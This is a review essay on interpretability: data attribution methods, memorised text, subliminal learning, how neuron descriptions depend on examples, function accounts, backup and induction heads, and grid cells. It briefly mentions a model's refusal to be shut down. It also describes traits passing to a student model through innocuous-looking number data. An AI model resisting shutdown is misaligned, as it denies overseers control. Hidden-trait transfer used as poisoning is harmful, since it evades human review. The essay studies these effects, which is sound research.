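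Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got much better results with two changes. Their method calculates the derivative through every update of the training run instead of approximating from the final weights. They also fix the initial weights and the order of the examples, because varying either can produce different networks from the same data, and no method can trace such differences to the data. This narrows the question to how this particular network would have turned out without certain examples. When they removed random 1% subsets, their predictions scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model that they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller data set), the score was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance.

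Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Bergson* by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model, 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.98, while the method of Grosse and colleagues scored 0.26. But MAGIC requires the training run as well as the data. If a developer has published only the final weights, outsiders can use MAGIC only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

The successes with language models were all for fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed because the numbers grew too large. Limiting the size of the numbers made them usable, but the method then scored only 0.17 and 0.22 when checked by retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, it worked well again, scoring 0.86 to 0.99. *How Faithful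 Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also finds that part of the error in related methods depends on the length of training and the learning rate.

Lee and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in random seed, batch size or optimiser. Rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs, with correlations of at most 0.09, but the patterns for whole kinds of data carried over. The arithmetic data came in four kinds: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and program code. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training. When the researchers continued training from the point where the skill was appearing but left out the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same amount of data at random.

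There is good evidence that this model learned to chain operations from worked examples, although the examples also had the same format as the test, which may account for some of the effect. The claim that it learned this from a particular passage is at best true of one training run, and might be false of another network with the same data and abilities.

Even accurate scores for single examples can mislead when the model can learn the same thing from several of them. If two documents state a fact and either is enough for the model to learn it, removing just one has no effect. Each document therefore scores zero, although removing both would remove the fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a similar case with four groups of data and shows that adding up individual scores can miss such joint effects.

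Repetition also makes it harder in practice to trace a fact to its source documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents had to be the source. TRAK, a common attribution method, found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had fifty. Adding decoys worded like the test question but about another function reduced this to almost nothing.

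Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss gradient for a word contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the trained model gives to the word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the words that state it get a hundredth of the weight they would get without the factor. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the data.

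### Matching text and memorised text

Searching the training data for the words of the output takes less compute. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. It finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, in about 4.5 seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the user can open web pages with the same words.

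Liu and colleagues warn against reading these documents as causes of the output, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the system as attributing memorised content. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model worked out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line of working appears in its training data. The model could have written that line because it had memorised it or because it had learned to do the calculation. Finding the document doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but retraining the model without it would help.

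A training document can also influence an output without matching its wording. In the largest model, the passages that most influenced the refusal to be shut down shared few words with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first, because each new name breaks up the matching text.

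Researchers can, by contrast, find memorised text in the final system. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of each token. Even if a model gave each correct token 90%, the probability of the whole passage would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, and they tested passages at ten-character steps through each book.

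Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the whole book.

The text of this book is therefore in that network's weights, and anyone with the weights and a copy of the book can check this. The check doesn't establish where the text came from, which is a historical question. The researchers took their books from Books3, a pirated collection that developers are known to have used, but another copy with the same words could have had the same effect. The fact that a network can recite a book also doesn't show that it draws on the book when it writes about something else.

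### A preference learned from numbers

People usually judge whether training examples explain an output by reading them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, use the following version:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
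2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to name cats. Any training on numbers might change a model's preferences, so researchers compare the student with control students. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students with the same settings on numbers from a model without the preference. The control students lost about as much general language ability as the original student but didn't acquire the preference.

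Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the cause inside the student. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a particular direction, and they found that training shifts the student's numbers in nearly the same direction. In control students, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model gave it the preference. Undoing the student's shift only along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

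Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer generally failed when teacher and student started from different weights. They also had a theoretical reason to expect this. If the two start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that shared initial weights matter a great deal but are not strictly necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small language models that includes versions with different initial weights and different orders of training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and among these the probability of naming it rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 19% of the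 students beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen, with its standard opening instruction, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without any instruction it did so in only 13%, not far above the 9% before fine-tuning. They also found the effect with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did find it when training all the weights of a Pythia model.

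The student learns from something in the data that a reader would not notice. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, and in OLMo models 5 to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one suggestion, that certain words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer persisted without the linked numbers in a later experiment cited by Blank and colleagues.

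So the student prefers cats because of its training data, although the data was not about cats. An explanation also has to mention the student's initial weights, because the same numbers would have had much less effect on a different model.

### The examples used to describe a neuron

The choice of examples also affects explanations that make no claim about training. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often run a collection of texts through the network, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most, and describe what those texts have in common. The description then depends on the collection as well as the neuron.

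Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In one collection of text, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Other collections suggested two quite different interpretations. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that people found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each neuron across four collections.

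The same neuron can seem to detect different things in different collections of text. Suppose a neuron counts the question marks in a sentence and adds the number of words in quotation marks. In a collection where every sentence is a question, sentences with long quoted titles activate it most, so it looks like a detector of titles. In a collection of prose without quotation marks, it looks like a detector of questions. Each description fits the examples people used to write it but would fail on the other collection.

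More varied examples help avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples for each neuron from at least two sources, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

Researchers now often describe features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Each feature is one term in a sum that approximates a layer's list of numbers r,

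r ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each s is the feature's strength in the current text. Training looks for directions that reproduce r closely while leaving nearly all the strengths at zero. The aim is to separate meanings that a single neuron mixes together, such as titles and questions.

This should make misleading descriptions less common, but the features still depend on examples. Researchers choose the texts used to train the autoencoder, and a distinction that rarely matters in those texts may not get its own feature. They also choose the texts from which a person or a language model writes the descriptions. A feature that responds to all legal language will look like a feature for contracts if the only legal texts in the collection are contracts. Testing the description on more texts from the same collection would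 not reveal the mistake. A description can also predict a feature's activity when the network has learned nothing, as happened with random networks. A better test would include statutes and court rulings, and change the feature's strength to see whether the output changes as the description implies.

### The process behind the data

Accurate predictions do not show that a network contains whatever produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested a model that had been trained on the orbits of planets and predicted their trajectories accurately. They fine-tuned it on a small data set to predict the force on a planet at each point. If the model had been using Newton's laws, it should have learned from these few examples to predict forces correctly in new cases. But when the researchers looked for a formula that matched its predictions, they found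 a nonsensical law of force.

Good predictions of orbits don't require Newton's laws. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a network might also continue a curve without calculating what causes it. The test only measures what a model builds on when it learns something new, so a network could conceivably use a law in a form that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't detect.

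Board games provide stronger evidence that a network can represent something behind its data, because researchers have changed the representation and observed the effect. In transformers trained only on lists of Othello moves, researchers could read the board position from the internal numbers. When they edited those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. The routes in the Sokoban agent passed a similar test. However, this is evidence only about the board. Moves in games between people also depend on what the players were trying to do, and a network could track the pieces without representing that.

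The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to find such structure by looking for the reasons behind patterns in a model's output. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with a thought experiment. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Scientists who know nothing about the rules watch two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. The scientists suspect some object travels between the sensors, and train a model to generate realistic sensor readings.

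ARC then supposes that the trained model fills a grid with random cells, runs the rules of the game, and outputs the state of the two sensor cells. The scientists could find the gliders there. They could also check whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals by looking for its five cells and confirming that nothing had blocked it.

The thought experiment assumes that the model simulates the grid, so it is not evidence that training would produce such a model. A much simpler model could match the frequency of the pattern without a grid or gliders, by making A fire at random and then making B fire 100 steps later in a tenth of the cases. A test like the one for orbits could distinguish the two. The scientists could add a third sensor ten squares along the diagonal from A and fine-tune both models on a few of its readings. The model with the grid already computes the state of that cell,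 including a glider's arrival 40 steps after it passes A, while the simpler model would have to learn the new delay from the readings.

Even with a grid in the model, the explanation can include too much from the training data. ARC proposes finding an argument that accounts for nearly all of the link between A and B in the training data, and calling a new pair of signals a glider only if the same argument covers it. In that data, gliders form by chance when the grid starts, so the argument will probably include how they formed. A glider from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another, crosses the sensors in the same way, but the argument would not cover it, so the detector would report an anomaly. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both signals, which would leave out how the glider formed, but is not sure that this will work.

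## What a part of a network is for

As with the gliders, what a part of a system does now is a separate question from how it got there, but people often mix the two up when they say what the part is for. "This attention head is for copying names" could mean that the head copies names and the network's answers depend on it, or that training kept the head because it copied names. Philosophers of biology have separate accounts of these two claims and often illustrate them with the heart.

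### Two accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Almost everyone would say that only the pumping is its function, and an account of function has to explain why.

Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as what it contributes to something a larger system can do. This is now often called its causal-role function. The heart contributes to the body's ability to carry oxygen to its tissues by pumping, while the sound it makes contributes nothing. But a doctor can use that sound to find a faulty valve, so in a system made up of patient, stethoscope and doctor, the heart's contribution is the sound. A causal-role function therefore depends on which ability someone wants to explain. Critics find this account too broad, because it would give a clogged artery a function in the body's ability to have heart attacks.

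Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function is an effect that explains why the part is there. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because those hearts made a thumping sound. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the account of selected functions, in which a part's function is the effect that past selection favoured. On this account, a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, so we can say it malfunctions. But a perfect copy of a heart that came together by chance would have no selected function, even though it would pump just as well.

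Experiments on a finished network can establish a part's causal-role function. Its selected function depends on what happened during training, so the same part could have different selected functions in two networks with identical weights.

People often guess at functions before they have evidence of either kind. They take what Daniel Dennett calls the design stance, predicting what a system will do by assuming that it works as designed. Anyone who sets an alarm clock can predict when it will ring without knowing what is inside. Dennett also applies the stance to organisms, with natural selection in place of the designer. The design stance saves a great deal of work, but its predictions fail if the system is broken or never had the supposed design.

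In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that biologists were too quick to invent an advantage for every trait, when some traits are by-products of others. Their example was St Mark's in Venice. Its domes rest on rounded arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Any dome built on arches has spandrels, but mosaics fill the ones at St Mark's so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the pictures.

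### Whether training selects parts

In evolution, organisms vary and some leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. Developers may train several networks and keep the best, but that selects whole networks, so it isn't obvious that a component can have a selected function.

One argument that a part of a network can have a function starts from the slope that training computes for each weight at every step. The slope compares the current network with one in which that weight is slightly different. Natural selection is much cruder, since an animal with an excellent heart may die of a snake bite. The strength of a connection in the finished network depends on how the connection affected the outputs earlier in training, so in Wright's sense the connection is there because of what it did.

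Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, a weight that has stopped affecting the loss falls to 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. A weight that stays large for much longer is probably still lowering the loss.

Without weight decay, a part can persist even if it does nothing useful. Each neuron in the two-bit network outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If a neuron's sum is negative for every training example, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't change them. The neuron stays as it is because it outputs zero, and on a literal reading of Wright's definition, outputting zero would be its function. Millikan and Neander avoid this result by requiring that selection favoured the effect.

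The argument against selected functions is that a slope only measures the effect of a small change while all the other weights stay fixed. Training never compares the network with and without a component, and it can divide one effect among many weights. For example, if the network that learned to multiply its input by 3 has two weights instead of one, its output is (u + v)·x. If training starts at u = 1 and v = 0, with no weight decay, the slope is the same for both weights, so they rise by equal amounts until u = 2 and v = 1.

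Each weight now has a clear causal role. For an input of 5, u contributes 10 to the output and v contributes 5. But training only favoured weights that sum to 3. If the network had started at u = 0 and v = 1, it would have ended at u = 1 and v = 2, with the same loss. u contributes two thirds of the output because it started out larger. Tripling the input is therefore the selected function of the pair, but neither weight was selected for its share of the output.

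If large networks spread credit like this over all their weights, only the network as a whole has a selected function. But they might not, because an attention head that alone copies names would get most of the credit for copying them. Researchers could test this by blocking the head's supposed effect throughout training and seeing whether the head still forms. Removing the head from the finished network tests only its causal role.

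### Backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gives the correct name, here Mary, a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. They described a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

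From the design stance, we would expect the model to fail without its three name movers. Wang and colleagues replaced each one's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removed the information about who should get the drink. The right name's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability, had been 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and this lead fell by only 5%.

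Other heads had made up for the loss. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of them behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Two heads that normally lower the right name's score also compensated. One lowered it less, and the other began to raise it.

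The word "backup" suggests a reason for these heads, and Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the reason might be dropout. This training technique sets a random selection of a network's internal numbers, perhaps a tenth, to zero at each step and scales up the rest to compensate. Any number may be missing on the next step, so the loss is lower if other parts can supply the same information. Developers switch dropout off when training ends. According to the hypothesis, GPT-2 has backup heads because dropout favoured networks that could cope with missing parts, which is a claim about selected function.

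McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top answer. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Later MLP layers, which tend to lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss in score.

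McGrath and colleagues write that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout played a part in GPT-2. Similar effects can have different causes, and removing a whole layer differs from removing three heads. A direct test would be to train GPT-2 small without dropout and then remove its name movers. The claim about causal role, that other heads supply the name when the name movers are missing, holds whether or not dropout contributed.

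McGrath and colleagues were puzzled by their finding, because nobody removes layers from a model in ordinary use, so protection against this looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest, while stressing that this is a conjecture, that the benefit may come during training. If updates occasionally break a component, a network that can do without it will have a lower loss, much as it would under dropout. This explanation has the same form as the dropout hypothesis, with accidents in place of a deliberate technique. It needs its own evidence that such accidents happen and that networks without them compensate less.

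### Compensation as a by-product

Compensation might have no purpose. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, a model might make up almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another.

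Some of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. Suppose there are two numbers, 4 in favour of the right token and 3 for something unrelated. Their combined size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by this gives the right token a score of 0.8. If we remove a head that contributed 1 of the 4, the combined size falls to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, so the score is 0.71. If we still divided by 5, it would be 3/5 = 0.6. Rescaling has made up more than half the loss, although no other head has changed what it does.

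Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of the compensation comes from normalisation. For one head in the last layer of the model Pythia-160M, it was the only possible source, because no later head or neuron could respond. Engineers include normalisation mainly to keep training stable. It would reduce the effect of removing a head even if training had never favoured robustness, so this part of the compensation is a spandrel, or by-product.

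Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative hypothesis that the layers of a model gradually refine its prediction. If each layer corrects whatever is still wrong, removing an early layer leaves more for the later ones to correct. They would then compensate as a side effect of their normal function, without any mechanism specifically for handling damage.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report related corrections in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they studied, layers partly cancelled what the previous layer had added. The average similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer in some cases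 added to the missing direction instead. Compensation after an ablation could therefore be a side effect of constant corrections, though the researchers caution that it may be a separate mechanism.

These corrections probably don't explain the backup heads, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families without the corrections. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link the absence to dropout, which both designs include. If they are right, dropout suppresses one process that might produce compensation, whereas in the story about backup heads it encourages compensation.

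Patrawala and colleagues also suggest a purpose for the corrections, though they did not test it directly. They suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token, and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the interpretations might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

Training seems to favour something that involves the corrections. The model OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern of them 5% of the way through training. They had begun to appear by 21% and grew stronger from then on despite weight decay. But this would also happen if they were an unavoidable side effect of some other useful change. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether the corrections are efficient or a consequence of the architecture's limits. They propose looking for changes to the architecture that reduce the corrections, since a lower loss with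 fewer corrections would suggest that the architecture's limits were causing them.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Ms" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues first identified such heads in small models in 2021.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)* gave induction heads a much larger purpose. It defined them by this copying and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both small and large models. Part of the evidence was that in small models, the heads appeared at the same point in training as an improvement in in-context learning, and removing them made in-context learning worse.

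Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, researchers can record the average output of the function vector heads on prompts that pair words with their opposites. If they add that output to a run where the pairs are scrambled, the model may still answer with opposites. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, the heads in each group also scored higher on the other group's measure than 90 to 95% of all heads.

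This correlation probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, the models got worse at tasks demonstrated by ten examples. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

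The earlier claim also relied on a different measure of in-context learning: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. So induction heads contribute to one ability that people call in-context learning and, in large models, contribute very little to the other. Cummins's account allows for this because it ties a function to a particular ability. It also allows for Wang and colleagues' finding that induction heads in GPT-2 small helped to signal that "John" was a repeat and where it had occurred before. None of these findings affects the claim that the heads copy repeated sequences.

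Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as the heads took on their later role. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider whether the changing heads do both jobs, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. They think this fits less well, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores substantially harms performance. But their conjecture doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

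When an attention head's function changes during training, what it was selected for depends on the stage of training. Training probably strengthened the head for copying at step 1,000 and for encoding tasks later. Biologists have the same difficulty with feathers, which may have kept animals warm long before any of them flew. Many biologists count only the more recent selection when they say what a trait is for.

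Each training step, however, lowers the current loss regardless of what might be useful 15,000 steps later. Induction heads therefore do not form *so that* function vector heads can develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the function vector heads. If the function vector heads then failed to form, induction would be one of their causes, but training would still not have favoured it for that reason. The induction heads that remain in large models still help to predict later text, so they are not mere leftovers of the kind that the researcher Naomi Saphra compares to vestigial organs.

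### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, and not merely as artefacts. They object to the common practice of using separate explanation methods for separate questions, such as which part of a picture most influenced a label. They say the answers don't explain how the network works as a whole, so they are little help in predicting what it will do in new situations. They want researchers to uncover the network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour.

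They recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks an ability down into simpler ones, localisation assigns these to parts of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from the resulting account. Their main example is research on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers sorted neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They used artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, to rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised particular curved objects instead of curves in general. The recomposition was the circuit whose weights the researchers set by hand.

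None of this requires appealing to a part's selected function. In Kästner and Crook's example, a neuron's function is what it contributes to detecting curves, as in Cummins's account, although their description of a component as something that "serves to achieve a specific function" sounds like a purpose. The test they find most convincing uses a circuit that nobody trained. Its parts therefore have no selected functions, but it responds to pictures much as the original does.

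A guess about purpose can still be a good way to find a hypothesis. William Harvey is said to have got the idea that blood circulates by asking why veins have valves that let it flow only towards the heart. Evidence about where the blood goes then established that it circulates. A researcher who wonders why a network has two mirrored pathways likewise needs evidence about what those pathways do.

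Talk of purpose is harder to avoid when Kästner and Crook discuss safety. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which expects the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A dysfunction is a failure to do what something is supposed to do, so a description of causal roles, which includes only what the parts actually do, isn't enough to identify one.

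Their own example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that it would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone". They also found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. These neurons were making their usual contribution to the model's output, and were probably also doing what training had favoured, because words in a picture are often a good clue to the text beside it. Neither account of function therefore gives us a reason to call them broken. CLIP's answer is a failure only for people who want to know what the object is, and they could have identified that failure before anyone looked inside the network.

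## How a network came about and how it works

Someone who asks why CLIP classified an apple by the label stuck on it, rather than by the fruit, could get two correct answers. One is that neurons responding to the written word raised the score for the thing it named. The other is that in CLIP's training data, the words in a picture were often a good clue to the text paired with it.

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished these two kinds of answer. His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and that cold air had arrived that day. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so selection had favoured birds that leave.

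Proximate causes explain how a network produces an output, and ultimate causes explain why it has the structure it has. The ultimate causes include the objective, the data and the learning rule. There is a good case for including these in an explanation of a trained network, even though an account of them need not mention any part of the running network. They are short enough to state, unlike the weights, and developers can change them to get a different network. A fact about them may hold for every network made the same way, whereas a circuit may exist in only one. A part of the finished network may also be a leftover that nobody would recognise as one without looking at earlier stages of training.

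### The recipe as an explanation

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people understand the code far better than the trained network. They think that, for now, our best understanding of a network consists of its architecture, objective and learning rule, plus a reference to its training data.

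Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a system can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite many instructional books, because any short list leaves out too much that matters. They expect that a short list would also leave out too much of any system that deals with the everyday world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No formula generates such facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

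The recipe is also more useful for building networks that do other tasks, because people can change it and train again. The weights alone are of little use beyond the original task.

But the recipe explains only why a network has its structure. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody can explain how such a network decides between a cat and a dog, and the recipe does not explain it either. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on card shuffles, and only about half matched their account of the mechanism. Nobody could have told from the task which ones would. The recipe is also short only because it names the data set instead of including the data. To find out what the network will do with a particular photograph, someone has to train it and then run it.

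Lillicrap and Kording allow that this may change. They imagine an intermediate language in which engineers could write a powerful network without training it. Researchers have since written small pieces by hand, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent. We no longer have to explain those pieces by the recipe used to train them.

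### Tasks that leave little choice

We could infer much more about the mechanism from the recipe if only one mechanism could do the task. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, think that hard tasks come close to this. They picture a landscape in which every point is a setting of the weights and the height is how well that setting performs. If there is one peak, any system that does the task well must have certain features, and "because the task requires it" explains why it has them. If there are many peaks far apart, a particular system's features are mostly an accident of history, and there may be no reason why it has them.

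Cao and Yamins propose that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and call this the "contravariance principle". Task A is harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins admit the principle is a tautology but draw practical advice from it. They advise researchers who want to model the brain to train networks on realistic tasks rather than simplified ones, and to make the networks only just large enough to solve them.

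Cao and Yamins draw their evidence from vision. Researchers trained networks to name the objects in photographs, without using any brain recordings. The networks' layers then predicted neural activity in successive areas of the monkey visual cortex at least as well as models fitted directly to the recordings. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers paired with the wrong brain area did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that this match would be a wild coincidence unless the task had pushed brains and networks towards similar solutions, much as swimming led several separate animal lineages to evolve fins.

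Still, a task with fewer solutions doesn't necessarily have similar ones. A network that computes (u + v)·x + c, trained on one example with input 2 and target 6, could triple its input or add 4. A second example, with input 5 and target 15, leaves only tripling. The task is now harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, and it allows only one function. But u and v can still be 2 and 1, or 10 and −7, and no further example will narrow them down. Something besides the task, such as weight decay or a smaller network, has to do that.

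Cao and Yamins accept that a task may have more than one solution, even where nature has produced only one. They say experiments must determine whether a given task is constraining enough to allow only one. They add that networks suit such experiments better than animals do, because researchers can rerun the optimisation with a different constraint and see whether the result changes.

### Grid cells

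The best-known dispute of this kind is about navigation. As an animal moves around, a place cell in its hippocampus fires at one or several locations. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained networks on path integration, which means keeping track of one's position from one's own speed and direction, and found units with similar lattices. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, summarised their result in one line: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells." (An RNN, or recurrent network, carries numbers forward from one moment to the next.)

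If so, the task explains the structure, and might also explain why brains have grid cells. To test how general the result was, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated square arena. They varied the architecture, the optimiser, the loss and the way the training targets encoded position. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had activity that could count as grid-like. A single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count. The 10% depends on which settings the researchers tried, and they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have raised the figure.

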